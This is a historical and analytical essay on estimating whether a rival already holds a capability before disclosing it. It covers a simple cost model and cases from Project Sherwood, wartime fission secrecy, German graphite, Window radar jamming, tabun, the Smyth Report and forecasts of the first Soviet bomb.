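# Judging whether rivals already hold a capability before disclosing it

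## Why it matters whether a rival already has it

Governments and companies often hold technical knowledge that they would benefit from releasing but that a rival could use against them. Before they declassify a document, license an export or publish a finding, they usually ask whether the rival already has the capability. If so, release gives little away, but otherwise it may save the rival years of work. They seldom know the answer and have to estimate it, often from evidence that the rival has good reason to hide.

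On September 25, 1956, four members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear research, considered whether to propose to Britain that the two countries release basic research on controlled nuclear fusion. The commission's scientists were trying to draw power from fusion in a secret programme called Project Sherwood. According to the minutes, *Meeting No. 1228* (1956), Harold Vance argued that release would bring more scientists to the problem and raise the chance of a major discovery. Willard Libby cited as a precedent the Smyth Report, the government's 1945 public account of the bomb project, which had disclosed the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, asked whether that release had improved the American process, and Libby said he believed it had. Strauss answered that the Russians had probably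 developed their own process from it, so he was not certain that the release had been desirable. The commission voted three to one for the proposal, with Strauss against.

Some evidence about the Soviet side was already public. That April Igor Kurchatov, who headed the Soviet institute working on fusion, had lectured on the subject at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. Time's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion* reported that Washington and London were both keeping their own programmes secret. On May 2 the MP William Warbey asked in the Commons whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). But many American officials thought the Soviet openness was a ruse to lure naive physicists into giving secrets away, according to *60 years ago*, a history by the international fusion project ITER. The commissioners' recorded discussion in September does not mention the lecture.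 The two governments did not announce complete declassification of their fusion research until August 30, 1958.

Other decisions depend on the same estimate. An export office asks about foreign availability, which is whether buyers can get a comparable product from outside the controlling country. A laboratory that publishes research, or a company that releases an AI model with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify), asks about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. An army faces the same question when it uses a secret device where the enemy can pick up the pieces. Proximity fuzes, for example, set off a shell or bomb as it nears its target. In the Second World War, the Allies' Combined Chiefs of Staff forbade their use anywhere the enemy could recover and copy one, as Kevin Allen recounts for the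 Warfare History Network.

Only some secrets raise the question of whether a rival already has them. The physicist Louis Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody else could find it out, but that others could work out the critical mass of uranium-235 needed for a bomb without his help. Quist builds on this distinction in *Security Classification of Information*, a detailed account of American doctrine written at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee. An adversary can learn an invasion date only by theft or leak, but it can discover a fact of nature, or a way of exploiting one, by its own work.

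### Levels of possession

Nobody had a working fusion reactor in 1956, so whether the Russians "had" fusion depended on what "having" it meant. A rival may know only that something can be done, understand the principle behind it, have a working version, or be able to make that version in quantity. Strictly speaking, a rival has a capability only once it has a working version.

The gaps between these levels can be very wide, and people have disagreed about which is the widest. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson concluded in 1982 that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, because other governments can then start their own programmes with confidence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, emphasised skill instead. He told Congress in October 1945 that some so-called atomic secrets were established science and had never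 been secret. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as purifying metals, which another nation could solve with enough money, labour and time. The largest class was the skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect any other nation to acquire quickly.

Both can be right, because proof that a thing works affects whether a rival starts, while industrial skill affects how long the rival then takes. Knowing the method can also reduce the cost of development. Quist's chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* reports that the United States spent about $10 million developing a warhead for use against hardened structures. By one estimate, an adversary who knew the successful approach could have done it for about $2 million, but would still have had to carry out a development programme. An official who reports that "they already know" therefore has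 to say what they know, since a rival can fully understand the principle and still be years from a weapon.

### A simple model of the cost

Let *q* be the probability that the rival already has the capability. Let *T* be the lead time, meaning the number of years a rival that lacks it would need to get it without the disclosure. Let *V* be the harm per year if the rival gains it, and *B* the benefit of disclosure to the side that discloses. Then

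expected cost of disclosure = (1 − *q*) × *V* × *T*

and disclosure pays when *B* is larger than this, which is the same as saying that *q* exceeds 1 − *B*/(*V* × *T*).

If each year a rival gains is worth *V* = 100, the lead time is *T* = 4 years and the benefit of disclosure is *B* = 100, then disclosure to a rival that lacks the capability causes a loss of 400. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if *q*, the probability that the rival already has the capability, exceeds 0.75. If the lead time is only one year, the loss is at most 100, and disclosure is worthwhile at any *q* above zero.

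Lead time therefore matters as much as possession. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the expected harm, and so does cutting *T* from four years to two. In the formula's terms, Libby was in effect arguing about *B*, the improvement in the American process, and Strauss about the time the Russians had saved.

Estimates of *T* have varied enough to reverse a decision. Quist's chapter on the duration of classification cites two. In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force thought a secret was unlikely to last five years and more likely to become known in about one. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, had rejected that sort of argument in 1948, citing submarine detection, which the United States had worked on for years and kept secret. In the example above, a lead time of one year makes disclosure worthwhile for almost any value of *q*, while a lead time of five years makes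 it worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.8.

American doctrine sets a minimum for *T*, though not a consistent one. In *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, Quist advises that secrecy is usually not worthwhile if adversaries could readily get the information themselves, and takes "readily" to mean with about a person-year of work or less. The only official figure Quist knew of, in the rules for the Smyth Report, was far higher. Those rules allowed the release of anything that fifteen competent scientists could discover in a college laboratory within a year.

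The formula leaves out some things that matter in practice. There is usually more than one rival, each with its own *q* and *T*, and the harms add up. The Soviet Union mastered uranium enrichment long ago, so American disclosure would probably have helped it little, but Washington kept much of the technology classified because other countries wanted a bomb and did not have one. Disclosure can also do slight harm even when *q* reaches one, because a rival that holds a result may not trust it, and confirmation lets it move faster. For that reason the Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's secrets, refuses to confirm or deny what outsiders publish on classified subjects. Delay can also be worth more than a yearly figure suggests. Quist reports the view that slowing the enrichment programmes of Brazil and South Africa gave opponents of nuclear weapons there time to win power and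 end them.

The rival must also be able to use what it learns. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) treat this separately from "counterfactual possession", their term for whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication helps attackers most in what they call a Goldilocks zone, where attackers are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to have made it. The model shows why if the loss from disclosure is multiplied by *a*, the chance that the rival can use what is disclosed. If, for illustration, *a* and *q* both equal the rival's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, then *a* × (1 − *q*) is 0.09 for a rival at 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 at 0.9. Quist's warning that old technology can be very valuable to less advanced countries therefore applies only to countries that can build on it or hire people who can.

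### Flaws in systems that both sides use

If a rival probably already has a weapon design, disclosing it does little harm. The case for disclosure is stronger when the secret is a flaw in software or a cipher that one's own side also uses, because disclosure lets people repair it. Staying silent about a flaw the rival probably knows about is harmful, since the rival may already be using it against one's own networks.

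Suppose a rival who knows of the flaw would do 100 units of harm a year, nobody would fix it for four years without disclosure, and keeping it for spying is worth 100 units in total. If *q* is the probability that a rival knows of the flaw, the expected harm from silence is *q* × 400, so disclosure is better once *q* passes 0.25. (This ignores attackers who learn of the flaw from the announcement and strike before users install the repair.) Intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for the judgment that only their own side can find or use a weakness. In the model, this is a claim that *q* is close to zero and will stay there. An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw for repair or keep it for intelligence use.

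Shevlane and Dafoe mainly ask how far this reasoning extends beyond software. They find that publishing software flaws often favours the defence, but object that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion without checking that it fits their own field. The conclusion depends on someone being able to make a repair and get it to the people at risk. A software company can send out a patch in days, but no patch can protect the listener if a new AI method makes it easier to imitate a voice on the telephone. Where no repair exists, the case for disclosure has to rest on the first model, and the rival's lead time matters again.

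### What counts as evidence

The best evidence that a rival knows something is that the rival has published it. The Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, J. G. Beckerley, said in 1953 that it was pointless to withhold reactor data once other nations were publishing the same data. But Quist notes that results take many months to appear in print and more to be indexed, so a classifier also needs an expert who hears what specialists tell one another. Rivals also miss some of what is published. In 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* printed an account of the Battle of Midway from which a careful reader could have worked out that the Americans had broken the Japanese naval code. The Japanese did not notice, and the Americans kept reading their messages.

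Spying can reveal what a rival has classified, which open sources by definition cannot. But an agency protecting its informants will give the classifier only a vague summary. In *Balancing Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, Quist suggests treating such reports as circumstantial evidence and perhaps holding them to a higher standard of proof, as some courts do.

Other methods measure proxies for possession. A market survey can establish foreign availability by finding comparable products on sale, though a listed product may be scarce or worse than the controlled one. A replication test, which checks whether existing tools can reproduce what a new capability does, is mostly evidence about *T*. It is likely to underestimate *T* because the testers know that the result exists and often know where to look, while a real rival may know neither. The rediscovery rate is the share of secret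 findings, usually software flaws, that someone else finds independently in a given period. It gives a base rate for *q*, but an average over many flaws is a poor guide to an unusually obscure one, and researchers have little way to count finders who kept quiet.

A rival's silence is the hardest sign to interpret. A country that publishes nothing on a subject may have nothing or may have classified everything, and Quist expects the latter in any field that matters to national security. Officials tend to fill the gap by mirror-imaging, or assuming that the rival has done, or failed to do, what their own side would have done. Quist's method comes close to this. Quist reasons that most advanced nations are at about the American level, so they would spend about as much effort on a problem as the United States did, and estimating the cost to them "should not be difficult". This assumes that they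 would choose the same problem and make the same mistakes. Three chapters later, Quist says it is very difficult to estimate when an adversary will develop a capability by its own efforts.

### The two errors

If an official wrongly concludes that the rival has the capability, disclosure in the first worked example gives up 400 to gain 100, a net loss of 300, and the disclosure cannot be undone. If the official wrongly concludes that the rival lacks it, the holder forgoes the benefit of 100 and keeps paying for secrecy that protects nothing. In one purchase that Quist cites, a part cost about $1,800 from a security-cleared contractor and $854 or less from an uncleared one. Secrecy also slows research when it keeps scientists from talking to their peers. In November 1945 the committee that drew up the first rules for declassifying atomic research saw good reasons for close control if war was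 likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty years.

Mistaken disclosure is also easier to see than mistaken secrecy. It may lead to a foreign weapon that people can trace, rightly or wrongly, to a particular document, as Strauss traced the Soviet diffusion process to the Smyth Report. Mistaken secrecy prevents discoveries, and no one is blamed for discoveries that were never made. This probably pushes officials toward secrecy, however likely it is that a rival already has the capability.

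American doctrine deliberately leans the same way. Under a 1966 Defense Department rule, classifiers who could not determine whether foreign countries knew of an American advance were to assume that they did not. Quist agrees, and defends the presumption by analogy with trade secret law, where an owner does not have to prove that no competitor holds the same secret because that is so hard to prove. But the difficulty of proof has no bearing on how likely the rival is to have the capability. The rule in effect sets *q* to zero wherever evidence is missing, and evidence is often missing because the rival is good at keeping secrets.

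Presuming that a rival lacks a weapon design is still defensible, since in the example a wrong disclosure does three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. For a flaw in shared software, the cautious assumption is that the rival already knows of it. With the same numbers, an agency that wrongly assumes the rival does not know leaves its own side open to harm of 400 to keep spying worth 100, while an agency that wrongly assumes the rival does know loses only the spying.

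## Wartime guesses about enemy science, 1940 to 1945

During the Second World War, scientists and commanders on both sides had to guess what the enemy knew, sometimes from its journals alone. The archives are now open, so historians can compare three of these guesses with what the other side actually had. The guesses were about graphite for nuclear reactors, foil strips that jam radar, and nerve gas.

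### Szilard's campaign against fission papers

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, more neutrons are freed, and if enough of those split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of fission. In early 1939, in New York, he began asking physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the campaign from interviews and the participants' papers.

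Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard wrote that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. The account of the quarrels with Fermi comes largely from Szilard's memory, though letters and telegrams document the rest of the campaign.

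By mid-March the Columbia group had found that each fission releases about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. Szilard's circle then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to secure credit, while editors held up the printing and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, despite doubting that anyone could keep important results from military experts. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They disliked secrecy, feared losing credit, and thought that German and Soviet physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. They also believed, wrongly, that an American news service had given the main result away. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true number is about 2.5.)

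The French were right about German physicists. That same month Wilhelm Hanle lectured on a possible uranium and graphite reactor, according to Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*. But this understanding had not yet led to a German programme. Weart credits the French paper with prompting one German physicist to write to the education ministry and two Hamburg scientists to write to the War Office, after which official research began. The paper had the same effect in Britain.

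Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. American journals continued until June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before publishing them. The government took no part. The *Physical Review* of June 15 still reported the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, because the physicists who discovered it had not seen its connection to fission.

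### Fermi's graphite figure and Bothe's

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water works, but at the start of the war only one plant, in Norway, made it, producing about 20 litres a year. Graphite, a form of carbon, was plentiful, but nobody knew exactly how strongly carbon absorbed neutrons. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption cross-section, the effective target area of its nucleus, at 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres), low enough for a reactor to work. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, by Szilard's account, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side and the figure stayed secret.

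Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens graphite and put a neutron source at the centre. They believed this graphite was probably the purest carbon that anyone made in bulk, but the American grades that Fermi's team tested contained less impurity. From the density of neutrons at different distances they worked out the diffusion length *L*, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before a nucleus absorbs them. The absorption cross-section is then

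σₐ = 1 / (3 × *N*² × σₛ × *L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering. Werner Heisenberg's theoretical estimate of 3 millibarns implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen found 36, which gave 9.2 millibarns.

To find out whether impurities were absorbing the neutrons, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. It absorbed 7% of the neutrons, but enough impurities to explain the result should have absorbed about 25%. They therefore attributed the absorption to the carbon itself, gave it an absorption cross-section of 7.5 millibarns, and concluded that it would hardly do as a moderator. A colleague had calculated that neutrons could not multiply if the cross-section was above 7.8 millibarns.

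The cause was boron, which absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon. Much of it had escaped as vapour during the burning. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) point out in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* that Fermi had run the same ash test two weeks earlier and found the same shortfall. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping, but the manufacturer's physicist dismissed the idea. In Germany, Hanle suspected this too, and reported in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result.

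Heisenberg later blamed Bothe's error for Germany's choice of heavy water. Weart accepts that the error turned Germany away from graphite, and thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Walker disagrees, arguing that Army Ordnance, which ran the German project, had Hanle's correction and chose heavy water because pure graphite looked too expensive. He adds that Heisenberg began blaming Bothe after reading in the Smyth Report that the Americans had succeeded with graphite.

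Park and colleagues go further and argue that German graphite really was unusable. Calculated with modern constants, the Siemens graphite has a neutron absorption cross section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite made for the first American reactor. The Americans owed most of that advantage to an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but its imports stopped in January 1940.

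The documents mostly support Walker and Park. In a review dated February 28, 1942, Army Ordnance acknowledged the boron and said that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure, but it considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. That last judgment was poorly tested. A former Siemens works director told Heisenberg after the war that the firm could have supplied purer graphite but nobody had asked for it. Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of a heat treatment, which removes most metals but leaves the boron.

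Fermi's secret therefore probably mattered less than Weart supposed. The Germans already had the 3-millibarn figure as Heisenberg's estimate. They would have learned from publication, months before Bothe's experiment, that a measurement agreed with it and that impurities were worth hunting down, but publication would not have given them the coke. A German journal printed the figure in 1942 because Kurt Diebner of Army Ordnance had mistakenly attributed it to Bothe, and the project still stayed with heavy water. The secrecy also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England had committed themselves to heavy water, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

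### Window and Düppel

Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves it reflects. A metal strip about half as long as the wavelength resonates and sends back a strong echo for its size. Bundles of foil-covered paper strips dropped from a bomber spread into a cloud whose echoes hide the aircraft from the radar operator. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel.

Britain held back Window, its radar-jamming strips, because anyone who picked one up could measure it and cut more, so the lead time after first use would be close to zero. Britain had been slow to develop the strips because it thought German radar was some years behind its own, but had them ready by early 1942, according to *Window and the RAF* (2011), a blog history. Frederick Lindemann, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would copy them and could start a new Blitz.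 The commands responsible for Britain's fighters and anti-aircraft guns kept them out of use until July 1943, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chaff (countermeasure)*.

Britain and Germany were each protecting a secret that the other already had. The Germans had been testing Düppel since 1941, according to the technical history *Düppel considerations*. They too shelved it for fear of giving the RAF a weapon against German radar, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

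The simple model in the previous section fails here. With *q* equal to one, it implies that disclosure does no harm, but Germany was holding back Düppel for the same reason that Britain was holding back Window, and British use would remove that reason. Anyone considering disclosure therefore needs to estimate both what a rival has and what the rival is refraining from using. By 1943 Britain was sending hundreds of bombers a night over Germany, while Germany was sending few over Britain, so blinding both sides' radar heavily favoured Britain whether or not the Germans already knew the technique.

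The accounts of the final decision come mainly from the memoirs of two men with a stake in it. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, claimed to have urged the use of Window "at repeated intervals for many months", in a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. Churchill wrote in his memoir, in a newspaper extract held by the New Zealand archive Papers Past, that experts expected Window to cut bomber casualties by more than a third. Ministers and commanders agreed to release it once the Germans could no longer endanger the invasion of Sicily by copying it.

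The RAF first dropped Window on the night of July 24, 1943, over Hamburg. It lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent, or 1.5%. In its main raids of the previous four and a half months, mostly on the Ruhr, it had lost about 870 aircraft, or 4.7% of those sent. At that rate it would have lost 37 aircraft over Hamburg. The raids on Hamburg that week killed tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians. Churchill wrote that bomber losses then "dropped to nearly half" for some months.

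On these figures, Window would have saved roughly 290 bombers, with some 2,000 men aboard, if it had cut the spring losses by a third, and about 435 bombers, with 3,000 men, if it had halved them. Both estimates are probably too high. German defences adapted after Hamburg and would have adapted sooner if Window had been used sooner, so an earlier start would partly have shifted the period of lower losses rather than lengthened it. The delay also gave Britain time to prepare its own countermeasures. German bombers dropped Düppel over England that autumn, but there were too few of them to bring back the Blitz. Waiting was easier to defend in early 1942, when Bomber Command was smaller and British radar less prepared, than in the spring of 1943.

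### Tabun and the advice to Hitler

Nerve agents disable an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles, and can stop a victim's breathing within minutes. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the first one, tabun, in 1936 while looking for pesticides. Germany had made more than 12,000 tons of tabun by 1944, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, but never used it.

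On May 15, 1943, Hitler held a conference that ended with a discussion of poison gas. Otto Ambros, who oversaw IG Farben's work on chemical weapons, later described it in testimony at Nuremberg, printed in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Volume VII*. Ambros warned that countries rich in ethylene could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly in tabun. Ambros said there were "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad", because a 1902 publication had described it and the related agent sarin appeared in patents. He added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would "very shortly" make them in much larger quantities, according to the continuation of the transcript on the history site PHDN.

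This is a defendant's account of his own good conduct. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, also attended the meeting and described it in his memoirs, but he too had an interest in appearing to have restrained Hitler.

Ambros was wrong about the Allies. *Nerve Gas* (1942), a June item in the American intelligence bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, passed on rumours of a German "nerve gas" in Russia and added that American chemists knew of no practicable agent of that kind. Another wartime summary, Lone Sentry's *Gas Warfare*, said that German agents did "not differ materially" from those of other powers. The Allies' closest equivalent was DFP, a related compound made in Britain by Bernard Saunders and first described in 1941, but it was much less deadly than tabun. Both sides were mirror-imaging, since the Germans assumed that the Allies had a weapon like theirs and the Americans assumed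 that Germany had nothing they lacked themselves.

The chemist Frank Dinan argues in HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* that Ambros misled Hitler on purpose. Dinan found no mention of tabun in the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912, and says that Ambros must have known the company's patent was secret. But the date may have been an honest mistake, if Ambros was half-remembering earlier research. *Pharmacists Adolf Schall and Ernst Ratzlaff and the synthesis of tabun-like compounds* (Petroianu, 2014) recounts that Schall, a pharmacist at Rostock, made a close chemical relative of tabun in 1898, and that his professor re-examined its structure in 1903. That work would have shown only that foreign chemists could look up a similar molecule, since nobody recognised how poisonous the class was until Schrader did in the 1930s.

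The warning that the Allies would catch up "very shortly" was a separate claim about lead time, and it was probably too pessimistic. Germany had taken about six years to get from Schrader's laboratory to large-scale production in 1942. An enemy with a captured shell could have skipped the discovery but would still have needed factories.

The advice may not have been decisive. Ambros testified that Hitler did not seem to want to use gas, though others around him did. The Allies also had large stocks of older gases and could have retaliated with them without knowing anything about tabun.

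### Two readings of missing papers

According to a popular account, another reason the Germans believed the Allies had a nerve gas was that papers on related compounds had vanished from foreign journals. The evidence for this is thin. Kirby, in *Nerve Gas*, says the Germans misread British censorship of pesticide research. AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare (2)*, a hobbyist's history, says the missing papers were American and the censors were really protecting DDT, which it wrongly calls an organophosphate like tabun. Ambros's testimony about the 1943 meeting mentions patents and a publication but no gap in the journals.

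While serving as an army lieutenant, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that papers on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary notice, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flyorov had also helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and Americans had published no response. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books suggests that the Nazi-Soviet pact may explain why they didn't respond.

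The influence of Flyorov's letter is easy to exaggerate. Soviet officials had already heard of the possibility. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had argued for military work on atomic energy, largely from papers published abroad. Flyorov returned from the front in 1943, after Soviet spies had confirmed that the Western project existed.

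A gap in the journals is good evidence of a secret project only if the gap would be unlikely without a project. Suppose an analyst sees a 30% chance that a project exists, and a project would produce the gap nine times in ten. If the gap would appear only one time in ten without a project, seeing it raises the analyst's estimate to 79%. If ordinary wartime censorship would produce the gap six times in ten without a project, the estimate rises only to 39%.

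The lack of papers on fission was better evidence of secret work than the lack of papers on tabun's chemical relatives. Laboratories in several countries raced to publish on fission in 1939, so readers could expect a steady flow of papers. The American papers stopped in mid-1940, when the United States was still at peace and had no general wartime censorship to explain their absence. Few people had worked on tabun's relatives, so readers had less reason to expect papers. By 1943 Britain and America were also both at war and had reason to censor research on insecticides for their own troops, which could explain the missing papers.

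An analyst could have told the two situations apart by checking whether papers on neighbouring subjects had also stopped appearing, and whether the specialists who had stopped publishing were still in their usual posts. Captured manuals and kit would have been better evidence than the journals. An army that has nerve gas, or expects to face it, has to train and equip its own soldiers against it, so this material could have shown the Germans that the Allies were not prepared. The American bulletin of June 1942 stated outright that its chemists knew of no such agent, although a German officer who captured a copy might have thought it was a bluff.

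## The Smyth Report and estimates of a Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the project that had built the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it. American physicists had kept fission research out of their journals since 1940, so the Smyth Report gave outsiders their first official account of which methods had worked. Over the next four years, officials, scientists and intelligence analysts tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would have its own bomb.

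### How officials decided what to publish

Smyth discussed a public report with two of the project's leaders, Arthur Compton and James Conant, in the autumn of 1943, and took on the job the following spring. Conant and Vannevar Bush believed that Americans needed some basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. General Groves was more worried about leaks. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and he thought they would give away its secrets piecemeal unless they knew exactly what they could discuss. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, calls these the scientists' argument and the military argument. In the foreword to Smyth's report, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more than it contained risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

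Opponents thought the report would help the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, who headed the British scientists in America, could not see why anyone would want to publish such a document. Reading it alarmed him, but he came to accept that a limited release might be the best way to protect the essential facts. On August 2 Groves and Conant spent two hours assuring Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the report revealed nothing vital. President Truman approved publication on August 9.

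In the spring of 1945 Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, had agreed on written criteria for the contents. According to Wellerstein, these were the first declassification rules for the bomb. Every item had to be important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and use to American researchers. It also had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
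- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs; or
- a team of fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

These criteria cover every quantity in the simple model of disclosure. The opening requirement is about the benefit *B*, the first two conditions are about *q*, the third is about the harm *V*, and the last limits the lead time *T* to one year.

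Tolman checked the final draft against the criteria paragraph by paragraph. A reviewer working this way can approve paragraphs that are harmless individually but useful in combination. Smyth pointed out in his 1962 essay *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that before the American project got under way in 1940, physicists already understood the principle of every method later used to separate uranium isotopes. Each principle could therefore meet the criteria on its own. But a reader of the whole book also learned which methods had worked on an industrial scale, something the Americans had found out only by building several kinds of plant at once.

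Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* gave whole chapters to plutonium production, gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic separation of uranium, but its chapter on the bomb itself was much thinner. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses Smyth's letters to show that reviewers removed all the work on ordnance, including implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives that made the Nagasaki bomb possible. They also removed the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry, since Groves reasoned that the average scientist could not do such work without materials that were out of reach. The basic nuclear physics stayed in, but Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, got two paragraphs, although it had consumed a fifth of the project's resources.

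### The Tolman committee

The report did not settle what should happen to the project's thousands of other documents. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to release reports on their wartime work. In early November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and Ernest Lawrence, who had developed electromagnetic separation. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history by the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), the members sorted a list of research and production topics into three categories. They recommended releasing the first immediately, thought releasing the second would serve the nation's welfare and long-term security, and wanted the third kept secret.

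The members doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long. Their case against close control depended more on how soon the next war might come than on how soon the Soviets might have a bomb. Groves cleared the plan with Truman in March 1946, and by the end of the year the reviewers had released about 500 documents, which many outside scientists thought insignificant. Willard Libby, the reviewer for gaseous diffusion, later supported releasing fusion research.

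### Whether the report helped Soviet scientists

A Russian translation had been typeset by mid-November 1945. Its publishers printed about 30,000 copies, many of which went to scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project. In the first American printing, Smyth had written that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products absorb neutrons, had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Someone in Washington reconsidered, and the edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted the sentence. The translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but restored the sentence, so they had evidently compared the two closely and could see what the Americans regretted printing.

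In the 1962 essay, Smyth still listed the cause of this effect, the absorption of neutrons by xenon, among the major secrets the report had kept. Readers of the first printing knew that the Americans had faced and overcome a serious problem of this kind, even if the identity of the substance stayed secret.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who worked on the French bomb, called the details in the Smyth Report invaluable to any country starting out, because they showed which lines of research could succeed. He still thought publishing it was wise, since complete silence would have led to worse leaks. Similarly, a Princeton nuclear policy scholar writes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Smyth thought that the report and Soviet spying both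 mattered little compared with the basic principles and the fact that the bomb worked, neither of which censors could have hidden.

Groves made much the same point in hearings before the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). The chairman, Brien McMahon, suggested that the Smyth Report had already given the world the fundamental science. Groves replied that the report contained only what people knew or could easily deduce, and that if this counted as fundamental, it had been known since 1939. He also said that the choice of route was probably less important than during the war, because everyone now knew the Americans had succeeded.

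The Smyth Report probably saved Soviet planners some effort in choosing routes and checking their progress, though it is hard to say how much because they were also getting information from spies. The report's effect on Americans is clearer. It set a limit on what former project workers could disclose without risking prosecution, and it kept public discussion on the physics rather than the engineering, which Groves considered the real secret.

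### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never. Gordin, a historian of the period, collects many of them in his essay *How Long Until Armageddon?* Two of the earliest come from other accounts. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes a proposal by Bush and Conant, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports what executives of the project's industrial contractors told officials in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

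| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947 to 1948 |
| Industrial contractors | June 1945 | American lead of 3 to 10 years in production plant | 1948 to 1955 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | About 10 years | 1955 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 |
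| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Robert Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later |

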